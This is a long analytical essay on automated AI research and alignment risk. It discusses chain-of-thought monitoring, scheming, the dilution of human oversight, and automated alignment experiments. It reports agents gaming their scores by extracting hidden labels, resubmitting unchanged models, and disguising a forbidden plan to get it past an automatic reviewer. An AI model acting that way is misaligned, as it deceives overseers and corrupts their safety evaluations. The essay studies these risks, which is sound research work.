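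This limit protects against false gains in capability much better than against false gains in safety. If a model has only learned to pass programming tests, its users will soon find that its programs don't work. But a model that has only learned to behave well in safety tests may appear safe until a situation arises that the tests did not cover. A loop could therefore keep producing more capable models, with mistakes about capability corrected along the way, while mistakes about safety remain.

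### Fewer people might understand the research

Researchers learn their field partly by doing the work. They remember which experiments failed, why a setting has its current value, and which results they never fully trusted. If AI systems do nearly all the research, people may read only the summaries, and new staff may never learn to do the work themselves. Eventually a company could lose the ability to check the research or continue it without AI, even if its managers still had the authority to stop the AI systems.

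The number of AI workers alone could raise alignment risk by leaving people too little time to check their work. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, then to hundreds of thousands, with AI making up the vast majority. A company with 5,000 people and 200,000 AI workers would have 40 AI workers for each person. Someone who spent two hours a day reading reports from those 40 would have three minutes for each worker.

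Anthropic's developers already produce far more code than they used to, and according to Der Spiegel, they still have to check what AI writes line by line because it too often doesn't work. This checking keeps them familiar with the details. As the AI becomes more reliable, they will have less reason to read its code, so they may understand it less well.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes enfeeblement, a similar process across society in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. A research system with harmful goals of its own might also sabotage the research, and people who no longer understood that research would be less likely to notice.

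However, people can do a smaller share of the research without understanding it less. No researcher has ever understood every part of a large AI project, and companies have managed by dividing the work and testing the results. AI can also explain unfamiliar code and keep better records than busy people do, and someone who writes less code may have more time to think about what an experiment means.

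The evidence for this danger is thinner than for reward hacking or declining safety in self-updating agents. The forecast about AI workers concerns how much work AI will do, and the code review example shows only what people do now. A company could measure the problem by regularly asking a team to explain an important result and reproduce it without AI. Taking a little longer each year might be acceptable in exchange for faster research, but if the team could no longer do the task at all, the company would have lost a practical way to return the research to people.

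### Which dangers joint research would share

Joint research could also shorten the time between generations. METR found that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled in speed while people still set the research agenda. If Weston and Foerster are right that people and AI together will find new paradigms sooner, their proposal would leave less time for safety testing, unless the teams used some of the time they saved to do more of it. But by Amdahl's law, the human part of the work limits how short the interval can become, and only research without people could remove that limit.

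Flaws can also spread in any laboratory that trains models on AI-written data or has AI grade the answers. A person who reads sequences of numbers is no more likely than an AI to see that they carry a tendency to cheat. In a fully autonomous loop, though, every system that checks the successor may be closely related to the one that caused the flaw, and so may miss the same flaws. If one checker misses half of all serious flaws, adding a second that makes unrelated mistakes would reduce the share that gets through to a quarter, but adding a copy of the first might still let through nearly half.

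Reward hacking can happen even when people write the tests, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Fable 5. The danger is greater when a system can change its own evaluator without human review, and Chen and colleagues think safety risks are concentrated in such loops. Making the test easier will often raise the score with less work than improving the model, and once the test has changed, people can no longer detect the mistake from the score. Even an unaltered evaluator may become outdated as the research progresses, and then someone has to decide that the goal needs to change.

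The loss of understanding is more a matter of degree. A joint laboratory could lose understanding too, if its researchers only approved what AI proposed. Researchers who regularly choose problems, design experiments and investigate failures would keep more of their skill. If nobody in a laboratory does any of this work, the knowledge will last only as long as the people who learned it before automation stay and remember it.

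## How a new paradigm can undo or improve existing safety methods

Even people who understand today's AI systems well could lose much of that advantage when the paradigm changes. Developers design their safety methods for the systems they have, so a method may stop working if a new kind of system lacks a feature the method relies on. This applies whether a person, an AI agent or a joint team found the new design.

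Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a clear example, because one paradigm shift made it useful and another could end it.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

A second AI system, called a monitor, can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate. Researchers from rival AI companies, universities and the UK government call this a new but fragile opportunity in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They report that models exploiting a flaw in their training or manipulating data have often said so openly in their chain of thought, for example by writing "Let's hack".

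The method works partly because of the transformer's structure. In a single pass, information moves only upward through a transformer's layers. To bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a word or part of a word, which becomes input for the next pass. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which uses one layer and needs the result of the step before. The model then needs at least ten passes, and only text can carry its results from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

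A model must write out some of its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem. People can usually understand this reasoning because the model learned to write from human text, though nothing in the architecture guarantees it. On easier problems, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues therefore caution that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

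Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made models' written reasoning more informative. Earlier chatbots could also reason step by step when asked, but the reasoning was part of the answer, and training had rewarded answers that looked helpful and harmless. RLVR mostly rewards the final result, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good. Developers adopted RLVR because it improved performance on mathematics and programming, but it also gave them a way to oversee models.

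### What a model without written reasoning would change

Researchers have already experimented with models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers. If the model in the example could feed the numbers at the top of its stack back to the bottom, it could complete all 1,000 steps without writing anything. It might be a better model, but the monitor would have no reasoning to read.

Companies hope to use monitoring in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that for this to work, advanced AI systems must "keep looking like LLMs" (large language models) with readable reasoning. If their reasoning isn't readable, developers might train another model to translate it into text, but a translation is weaker evidence. A model that uses written text as its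 working memory depends on that text to solve the problem, whereas a translator could make mistakes without affecting the model's performance.

This source of oversight is already weakening within the current paradigm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

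Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models specifically for monitorability made their reasoning more useful to a monitor, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet clear how well the gains last through further training. The approach also requires the text to contain information about what the model will do, so it would not make monitoring work again for a model that had stopped writing its reasoning.

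A company can also decline to use a new architecture. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability before they adopt one, and explain their decision publicly if they release the model. They don't want companies to promise to always preserve readable reasoning, because another training method might improve alignment enough to outweigh the loss of monitoring. Developers have to weigh the gain in capability against a loss of oversight that is harder to measure.

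### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a much larger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, eventually will. Nobody yet knows how such an algorithm works, but the brain is evidence that one exists. The same basic brain design, simple enough for the human genome to specify, let people invent farming, science and computers without any redesign for each task.

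Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early and attracts attention and money. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive, when few people would notice it. Once it reached human-level understanding, further progress would be comparatively easy.

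Byrnes guesses that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and that training might need only one gaming chip. These estimates rest largely on opinions about what the brain computes, which Byrnes doesn't defend in detail in the essay.

Byrnes doubts that language models will find this paradigm by themselves, but is "not sure I even care" whether they do, because the danger comes from what happens afterward. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that methods that work on language models would fail under the new paradigm, mainly because language models get most of their abilities, and with them their fairly decent behavior, by imitating people. In a partly made-up example, a model has a $10^{-50}$ chance of producing a difficult proof before training, 0.1% after learning from text and 30%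 after all later training. Learning from text multiplied the chance by $10^{47}$, and later training multiplied it by only 300. Later training mostly selects among behaviors that the model already has, and many of those are kind and honest because many people are.

A brain-like system would learn about people without copying them. If it watched someone wait in line for ice cream, it would learn that waiting in line gets you ice cream, but it wouldn't come to care about the line or the people in it. What it wanted would depend on its reward function, the code that determines which outcomes count as good. Byrnes says nobody knows what code to write and expects that, without a solution, the system would treat people as things to manipulate.

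| Safety method | Why it can work on language models | Why Byrnes expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | The model has already learned decent behavior from text, and training selects it | The system has no such behavior to select |
| Testing before release | The model's parameters usually stay fixed afterward | The system keeps learning and may later work out what it failed to understand in the test |
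| Supervision by a weaker, trusted AI | The supervisor can check a sample of the work | Each decision may depend on months of learning that the supervisor hasn't had |
| Government tracking of large data centers | Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power | Training takes so little that tens of thousands of groups could do it |

Some of these failures could happen even if only part of the theory is correct. Earlier tests would also be less reliable for a language model that kept learning after release. Byrnes adds that heavier use of reinforcement learning could weaken the influence of human text in language models too. The data center argument is much more speculative because it depends on the estimate that training would need very little compute.

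In early 2026, Byrnes told the interviewer Liron Shapira that the power of language models was somewhat surprising, but still expected them to struggle more the further they got from their training data. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 weaken that claim. In the 2025 essay, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large prize, and a proof found with AI followed in November 2026. However, mathematics has exact tests for success, so a model could do well there and still be unable to found and run a company without help, Byrnes's usual example of an ability that language models lack.

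### How much warning there would be

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Byrnes's first essay that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come before the powerful version. Companies would probably combine the weaker version with language models and run it on very large clusters while it was still inefficient. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

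Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a powerful system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Greenblatt estimates that even in Go, a system like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

Byrnes anticipates part of this reply and asks what would let the new paradigm do impressive work but keep it well short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of research. Greenblatt answers that the first human-level systems might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and that closing that gap would take time. This is the more plausible account of how technologies usually develop, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but it is still a forecast about an algorithm that nobody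 has seen.

If Greenblatt is right, safety researchers would have early versions to study. Systems that still learned partly by imitation might also keep some of the behavior that makes language models easier to align, at least for a while.

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives another reason to expect continuity, though the essay is a reply to people who think the need for a new paradigm puts advanced AI far in the future. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last major shift was $t$ years ago, one version of the rule puts the chance of another within $x$ years at

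$$\frac{x}{t+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important shift is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Alexander expects companies to look for a new paradigm mainly when scaling up language models stops working. Progress would then continue from the same point at about the same rate.

Even so, a smooth rise in capability could bring an abrupt loss of safety methods. If a company replaces its model with one that reasons without text and scores one point higher, the gain in capability is ordinary, but the company loses a monitor it may have relied on for years. Forecasts of smooth progress are therefore only partly reassuring.

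### Paradigms that might be safer

A new paradigm could also make AI easier to control, as RLVR did when it made written reasoning more informative. Some researchers want to look for such a paradigm.

In a February 2025 paper, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about the data it had seen. Another would answer questions by combining the predictions of many theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. To judge whether an action $a$ is dangerous, it would calculate

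$$P(\text{harm}\mid a) = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{harm}\mid a, \text{theory } i)$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that theory $i$ is correct. Suppose the leading theory has a weight of 95% and puts the risk at 0.1%, while a rival with a weight of 5% puts it at 60%. The combined risk is about 3.1%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would report 0.1% and might let a dangerous action go ahead.

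Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research, including AI safety research, and as a check on AI agents. It could suit human-AI research particularly well because people would still decide what to do with its answers.

The main objection to Scientist AI is that people want AI that acts. A system that reliably predicts the results of actions can become the core of an agent if someone adds software that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents, and might do so even if a safe alternative exists. Using Scientist AI as a check on agents partly answers this objection, but it would have to predict the results of an agent's plans about as well as the agent could.

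Weston and Foerster's hope that AI could help people build provably safe systems has become more realistic since 2025, because AI is now very good at proofs.

Before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe, someone must define "safe" precisely enough for a proof, which is difficult. A proof might establish that a program never sends data outside a company's network, but that would not rule out harmful advice to the company's employees. Proving that a system will never seriously harm anyone would require a mathematical definition of serious harm and an accurate model of the world the system acts in. Proof checkers can find mistakes in the reasoning, but they can't detect whether the definition leaves out something people care about. Better AI mathematicians would therefore solve only part of the problem. Proofs of narrower properties could still be valuable, for example in the software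 that limits what an AI system can access.

There may also be hope for making Byrnes's brain-like paradigm safe. Programmers would choose the reward function directly, which would give them more control than evolution had over human desires. The human brain also learns from rewards, yet most people care about others to some degree. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a reward function can produce compassion, and is trying to find out how. This research would have to produce results before the paradigm arrived.

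### Faster discovery and the time left for safety

If joint research finds new paradigms sooner, as Weston and Foerster argue, existing safety methods may also fail sooner. How much this matters depends on how much safety work people can do in advance.

Suppose a new paradigm needs six years of safety work. Four years of that work is general and can begin now, but the other two years of work can begin only once people know the design. Suppose also that powerful systems follow two years after the paradigm is discovered.

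| Years until the discovery | Safety work done before the discovery | Safety work done before powerful systems arrive | Shortfall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 6 years | None |
| 10 | 4 years | 6 years | None |

In this invented example, finding the paradigm in one year instead of four leaves the safety work half finished, and delaying the discovery beyond four years brings no further benefit. If none of the safety work could start until the discovery, an earlier discovery would leave the same amount unfinished. Byrnes thinks useful preparation is possible now because researchers can already study brains. Weston and Foerster also want safety research to begin now, before companies have fully deployed these systems.

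Joint research might also speed up the safety work. If it shortened that work as much as it shortened the search, there would be no new shortfall. But evidence that people and AI find new methods quickly would not support the claim that they speed up safety work equally. If Weston and Foerster are wrong about speed and joint research is slower, the extra time to prepare could be an argument for it.

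The direction of the search also matters, because finding a safer paradigm early would help. People who help choose research problems could look for designs that are easy to oversee. They would need to test whether a design is easy to oversee, because researchers can easily persuade themselves that it is. According to Byrnes, almost everyone doing the most dangerous work on alternatives to language models already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness".

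Weston and Foerster could reply that people who take part in a discovery will understand it better. They expect joint research to add to human knowledge at every step. A researcher who helped develop a new architecture might quickly see that an existing monitor relies on a feature the new design lacks, while someone who received the finished system from AI agents might have to work this out from scratch.

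This is an advantage, but researchers can understand how to build a system without understanding what it has learned. People invented both the transformer and RLVR, and Korbak and colleagues still describe knowledge of what makes a model's reasoning monitorable as "in its infancy". Participation would also help less if development were as fast as Byrnes expects, because the researchers would have little time to turn their knowledge into working safeguards. Their experience would also spread less easily than the method, since a competitor could use a published method without having learned what its inventors learned from their failures.

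## How automated research could lower alignment risk

Each new kind of AI system creates more safety work, and few people can do it. Thousands of AI agents could help by testing models, looking for flaws and trying fixes at any hour. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

Developers planned this before they had agents that could carry it out. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) states the company's goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems. In AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described OpenAI's plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He acknowledged that OpenAI would first have to align the automated researcher.

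### Carlsmith's analysis

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the reasoning behind such plans, which is roughly as follows.

1. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a great deal of difficult research.
2. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, people will probably run out of time unless companies hold back.
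3. An AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier.
4. People should therefore build that AI first and use it to help with the rest.

Carlsmith calls this intermediate goal an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". The goal doesn't require people to leave the research. They could let the AI work without interruption, check its results as they appear and step in when they find a problem.

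The third step shows only that the intermediate goal is the easier of the two, so people might still fail to reach it. Carlsmith sets three conditions for success. People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad. They must deal with scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developers to gain power. They must also give the work enough time, computing power, staff and data.

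Carlsmith spends most of the essay on the first condition. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Some resembles biology or physics, where people judge an idea by testing its predictions in experiments. The rest is conceptual, meaning people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. One example is an argument that a method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental kind, because people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. Their record in philosophy and in predicting the future is much weaker.

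The proposed solution is to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other specialties would then try to reach the right results with the AI's help, perhaps by listening to two copies debate. If a technique worked reliably, people might use it on alignment questions that they can't judge unaided. But string theorists can check the physicists' answers, while many conceptual questions about alignment have no agreed answer to check against.

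Scheming would make all of this harder, because an AI that schemed could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems good enough for the job may not scheme, particularly if they resemble current models, and that people may be able to detect or prevent scheming if it arises. The remaining option is to use possible schemers only for work that people can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would treat it as temporary at best.

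Even a trustworthy AI would need time to do alignment research. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush this research during an intelligence explosion, so in this analysis automating it reduces the need to slow capability research but doesn't remove it.

### Agents that studied how to supervise stronger models

Anthropic tested part of the plan in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a research problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a way to train the stronger model so that it ends up much better than the weak one.

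The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method with a PGR of 0.23 brings the student to 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 brings it to 79.4%.

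The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings. One of their methods estimated which of the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong, partly from the student's predictions, and corrected them before training. Another trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them.

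The comparison favors the agents in some ways. They had far more working time, and they could invent methods while the people only tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to do well on that test.

Results on other data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The team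 tried only this method, in a simple form, so others might still work there.

To set up the experiment, people chose the problem, the models and the data, devised the score and hid the correct labels. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. This small amount of human direction helped, as it did when Weston's team built benchmarks, but making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps made their work worse.

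The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the teacher. They found some hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Someone who understood the purpose of the experiment had to recognize them as cheating, because they looked like progress from the score alone.

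### Agents that repaired known alignment failures

In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first experiment, covered ten alignment failures instead of one research problem. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

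The agents tried to raise scores on three to five safety tests at once. The team combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An agent could not copy the behavior of a better model, so any improvement had to come from its own method.

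For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehavior in nearly all the comparisons that used Petri, a tool in which an AI talks with the model and tries to provoke misbehavior.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Model use cost about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the chips, and the people earned $150 an hour.

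The comparison favored the agents, as the team acknowledges. The agents could revise their methods after each trial, while the people could not, and the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. A better test would have let the people revise their ideas too.

In another comparison, more relevant to joint research, the team gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let the agents in 30 other runs choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the view that agents need expert ideas for this kind of work, though Weston and Foerster could rightly reply that supplying an idea at the start is not collaboration.

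The agents mostly refined known methods. On the problem of models giving in to users, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach from earlier research. When the team accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better on one failure in the Petri audit and worse on another.

The closest test of the larger plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the team didn't test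 whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automatic reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the count includes only cheating the monitor caught, and the team doesn't think its agents were trying hard to hide.

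Both experiments come from Anthropic, which sells the models that did the research. The company has published the code and, in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, invites others to use it on their own models, so outside groups can check the results.

### When a safety claim is wrong and nothing appears to fail

Anthropic chose problems that could be scored. But false gains in safety are harder to notice than false gains in capability, and a model that has only learned to look honest may score as well as an honest one. It isn't safe to test whether a model is honest by giving it real power and watching what it does.

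*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI was scheming. The central difficulty is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly. Many safety tasks combine a part that someone can check with a part that needs judgment.

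| Task | What people can check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program never sends out private data | Whether the proof is correct | Whether this is the property that matters |
| Make a model resist disguised harmful requests | Whether it refuses requests left out of its training | Whether real attackers will find other disguises |
| Search for situations where a model misbehaves | Whether each reported failure is real | Whether the search missed something serious |
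| Decide whether a model is scheming | Whether each experiment ran correctly | What all the evidence together implies |

Scientists have often corrected mistaken judgments through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could be wrong for decades without doing serious harm. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

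Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to catch than human researchers' errors. If developers train an AI on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is about.

Combining evidence is another source of error. Suppose people start with a 10% suspicion that a model is scheming, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it isn't. Ten studies then find no sign of scheming, and each result is twice as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe become

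$$9 \times 2^{10} = 9{,}216 \text{ to } 1$$

and the suspicion falls to about 0.01%. But if all ten studies rest on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, they count as only one. The odds are then 18 to 1, and a suspicion of about 5% remains. A thousand copies of one AI could produce an enormous amount of evidence with this weakness, and every individual study might be sound.

Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, expecting automated alignment researchers to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, so that developers can improve their safeguards along the way. Leike accepts that research taste may be hard to automate but suggests that models could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repetition would expose results that came from luck, but it would do much less to expose a mistaken assumption that the models share, since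 every copy would probably make it again.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to examine closely. They also want researchers to test oversight methods on problems where specialists know the answer but the people using the method don't, which is close to Carlsmith's proposal. There is not yet strong evidence that either approach works for judgments about scheming.

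### Clune's reasons for building self-improving AI

The AI researcher Jeff Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, uses the prospect of automated safety work to defend building such systems. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, and gives three reasons:

- Superintelligence could cure diseases, relieve poverty and reduce damage to nature, and these benefits probably outweigh the risks.
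- Humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help to make it go well.
- The same methods can make AI development safer.

Clune takes the dangers seriously, and co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that called for more attention to them. The expected benefits don't favor either approach, because Weston and Foerster hope for similar ones from joint research. With a slower, safer approach, people would die of diseases that an earlier superintelligence might have cured. The choice depends on whether the added safety is worth that delay, and Clune doesn't estimate either one in his essay.

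Clune states the inevitability claim as a belief and doesn't argue for it. The weaker version is that other companies will go ahead whatever one researcher does. That is plausible, given how many are already trying, and it gives a careful researcher some reason to join them. The stronger version, that humanity could not choose otherwise, is much harder to defend. OpenAI, a leading competitor, says that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue and that the decision should depend on human control and democratic choice. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki thinks people can steer progress in AI capabilities and have so far steered it mostly toward RSI.

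Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive, its timing and safeguards are still uncertain. Another company brings more money and talent to the field and puts more pressure on competitors, which could make it arrive sooner. Starting one is justified only if its safety work reduces the danger by more than this extra speed increases it. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and do more as the technology becomes more powerful, but gives no budget for this and no condition under which the company would stop. Clune's interest in the conclusion as a founder doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want firmer commitments.

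The claim about safety methods is better supported. Clune and others at Recursive have worked on Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and on Automated Capability Discovery, which uses a model to explore what models can do. Such searches suit automation because people can check any failures that turn up. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since it may have covered the wrong places. Neither method requires an AI that improves itself, so a joint human-AI laboratory could use both.

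### If capability research speeds up more than safety research

Suppose that, without automation, dangerous capabilities are ten years away and the necessary safety work will take eight. The safety work finishes two years early. Automation then makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. The dangerous capabilities now arrive after one year, and the safety work takes

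$$\frac{8}{3} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

so it finishes about 20 months late. Both kinds of research are faster than before, yet the world has become more dangerous. In this example, safety research has to speed up by at least 0.8 times as much as capability research to finish in time.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks capability research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment, because companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue, while judging alignment depends on people who may be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take much longer.

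Carlsmith notes that alignment research has an advantage because its experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. This could change if the alignment problem turned out to lie in the earliest part of training, which uses the most computing power.

Companies can influence the balance between alignment work and other AI research through how they use their agents. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for directing the labor of the most advanced AI systems toward safety. *Automated AI R and D and AI Alignment* describes the aim as keeping alignment work in proportion to the rest of AI research.

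Suppose safety research starts with 5% of a company's agents, and each kind of research speeds up with the square root of the number of agents assigned to it, so four times as many agents double its speed. The company can then close the gap by giving safety about 27% of its agents. It could instead use agents only for safety at first, while capability research continues at human speed.

| Arrangement | Years until dangerous capabilities | Years until the safety work is done |
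|---|---:|---:|
| No automation | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Capability research 10 times as fast, safety research 3 times | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Same agents, with safety's share raised from 5% to 27% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Agents work only on safety for the first 1.9 years | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Moving agents looks like the better choice in the table because nobody has to wait, which assumes that more agents can speed up every part of the safety work. If a quarter of that work is human judgment that nobody can speed up, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to four times, and the work takes at least two years with any number of agents. Capability research would then get ahead of the safety work if it went more than five times as fast. A company has to rely more on slowing capability research when safety claims are harder to check.

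Staging also has a practical problem, because computing power withheld from one model can go to others. When security restrictions limited work on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to restricted computing power. A company that held back capability research on one model would therefore have to reserve the chips for safety work, or its researchers would probably use them to improve another model.

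## Whether human involvement works as a safeguard and can last

Slower capability research gives people more time to catch problems. How well they can use that time depends on their role in the research loop.

### Four human roles

| Role | What the person must understand | Time the role takes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | What people need, and how a system could meet the wording of a goal without its purpose | A few days at the start, then a fresh look whenever results come in |
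| Choosing directions | What a successful result would make possible, and which safeguards it might break | Hours or days for each direction |
| Approving changes | What the change does, alone and together with the rest of the system | Minutes or hours for each change |
| Auditing results | How the tests could mislead, and which assumptions many results share | Days for each result, though an auditor can take a sample |

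Setting goals takes so little time that a company could keep doing it no matter how fast its agents became. But it is a weak safeguard by itself, because the person who set the goal may never see what the agents do to pursue it.

People who choose research directions can prevent harm that no later reviewer could undo. For example, if they refuse experiment compute to an architecture that reasons without text, they keep the chain-of-thought monitor working, and they only have to make that decision once. But they have to foresee the problem before any experiment has revealed it. They also have less control if agents write the shortlist, because they don't see the proposals the agents left out.

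Most people take "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves changes. This works only if the reviewer reads the harmful change, recognizes the harm and has the authority to refuse it. An auditor works afterward and can look for patterns across many changes, but may find a problem too late. For example, an audit might reveal that a training method had taught a model to cheat. That finding is much more useful before the company releases the model than after the model has designed its successor.

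### How much a reviewer can read

Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers missed more faults when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour, and they tired after about an hour. A careful reviewer who read 400 lines an hour for four hours a day could read 8 changes a day if a typical change were 200 lines long.

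If each agent makes five changes a day, a person with three agents has 15 changes to read and gets through about half. OpenAI's research staff were already using roughly three agents per person in August. With 40 agents, a person would have 200 changes a day to review and would read 4% of them.

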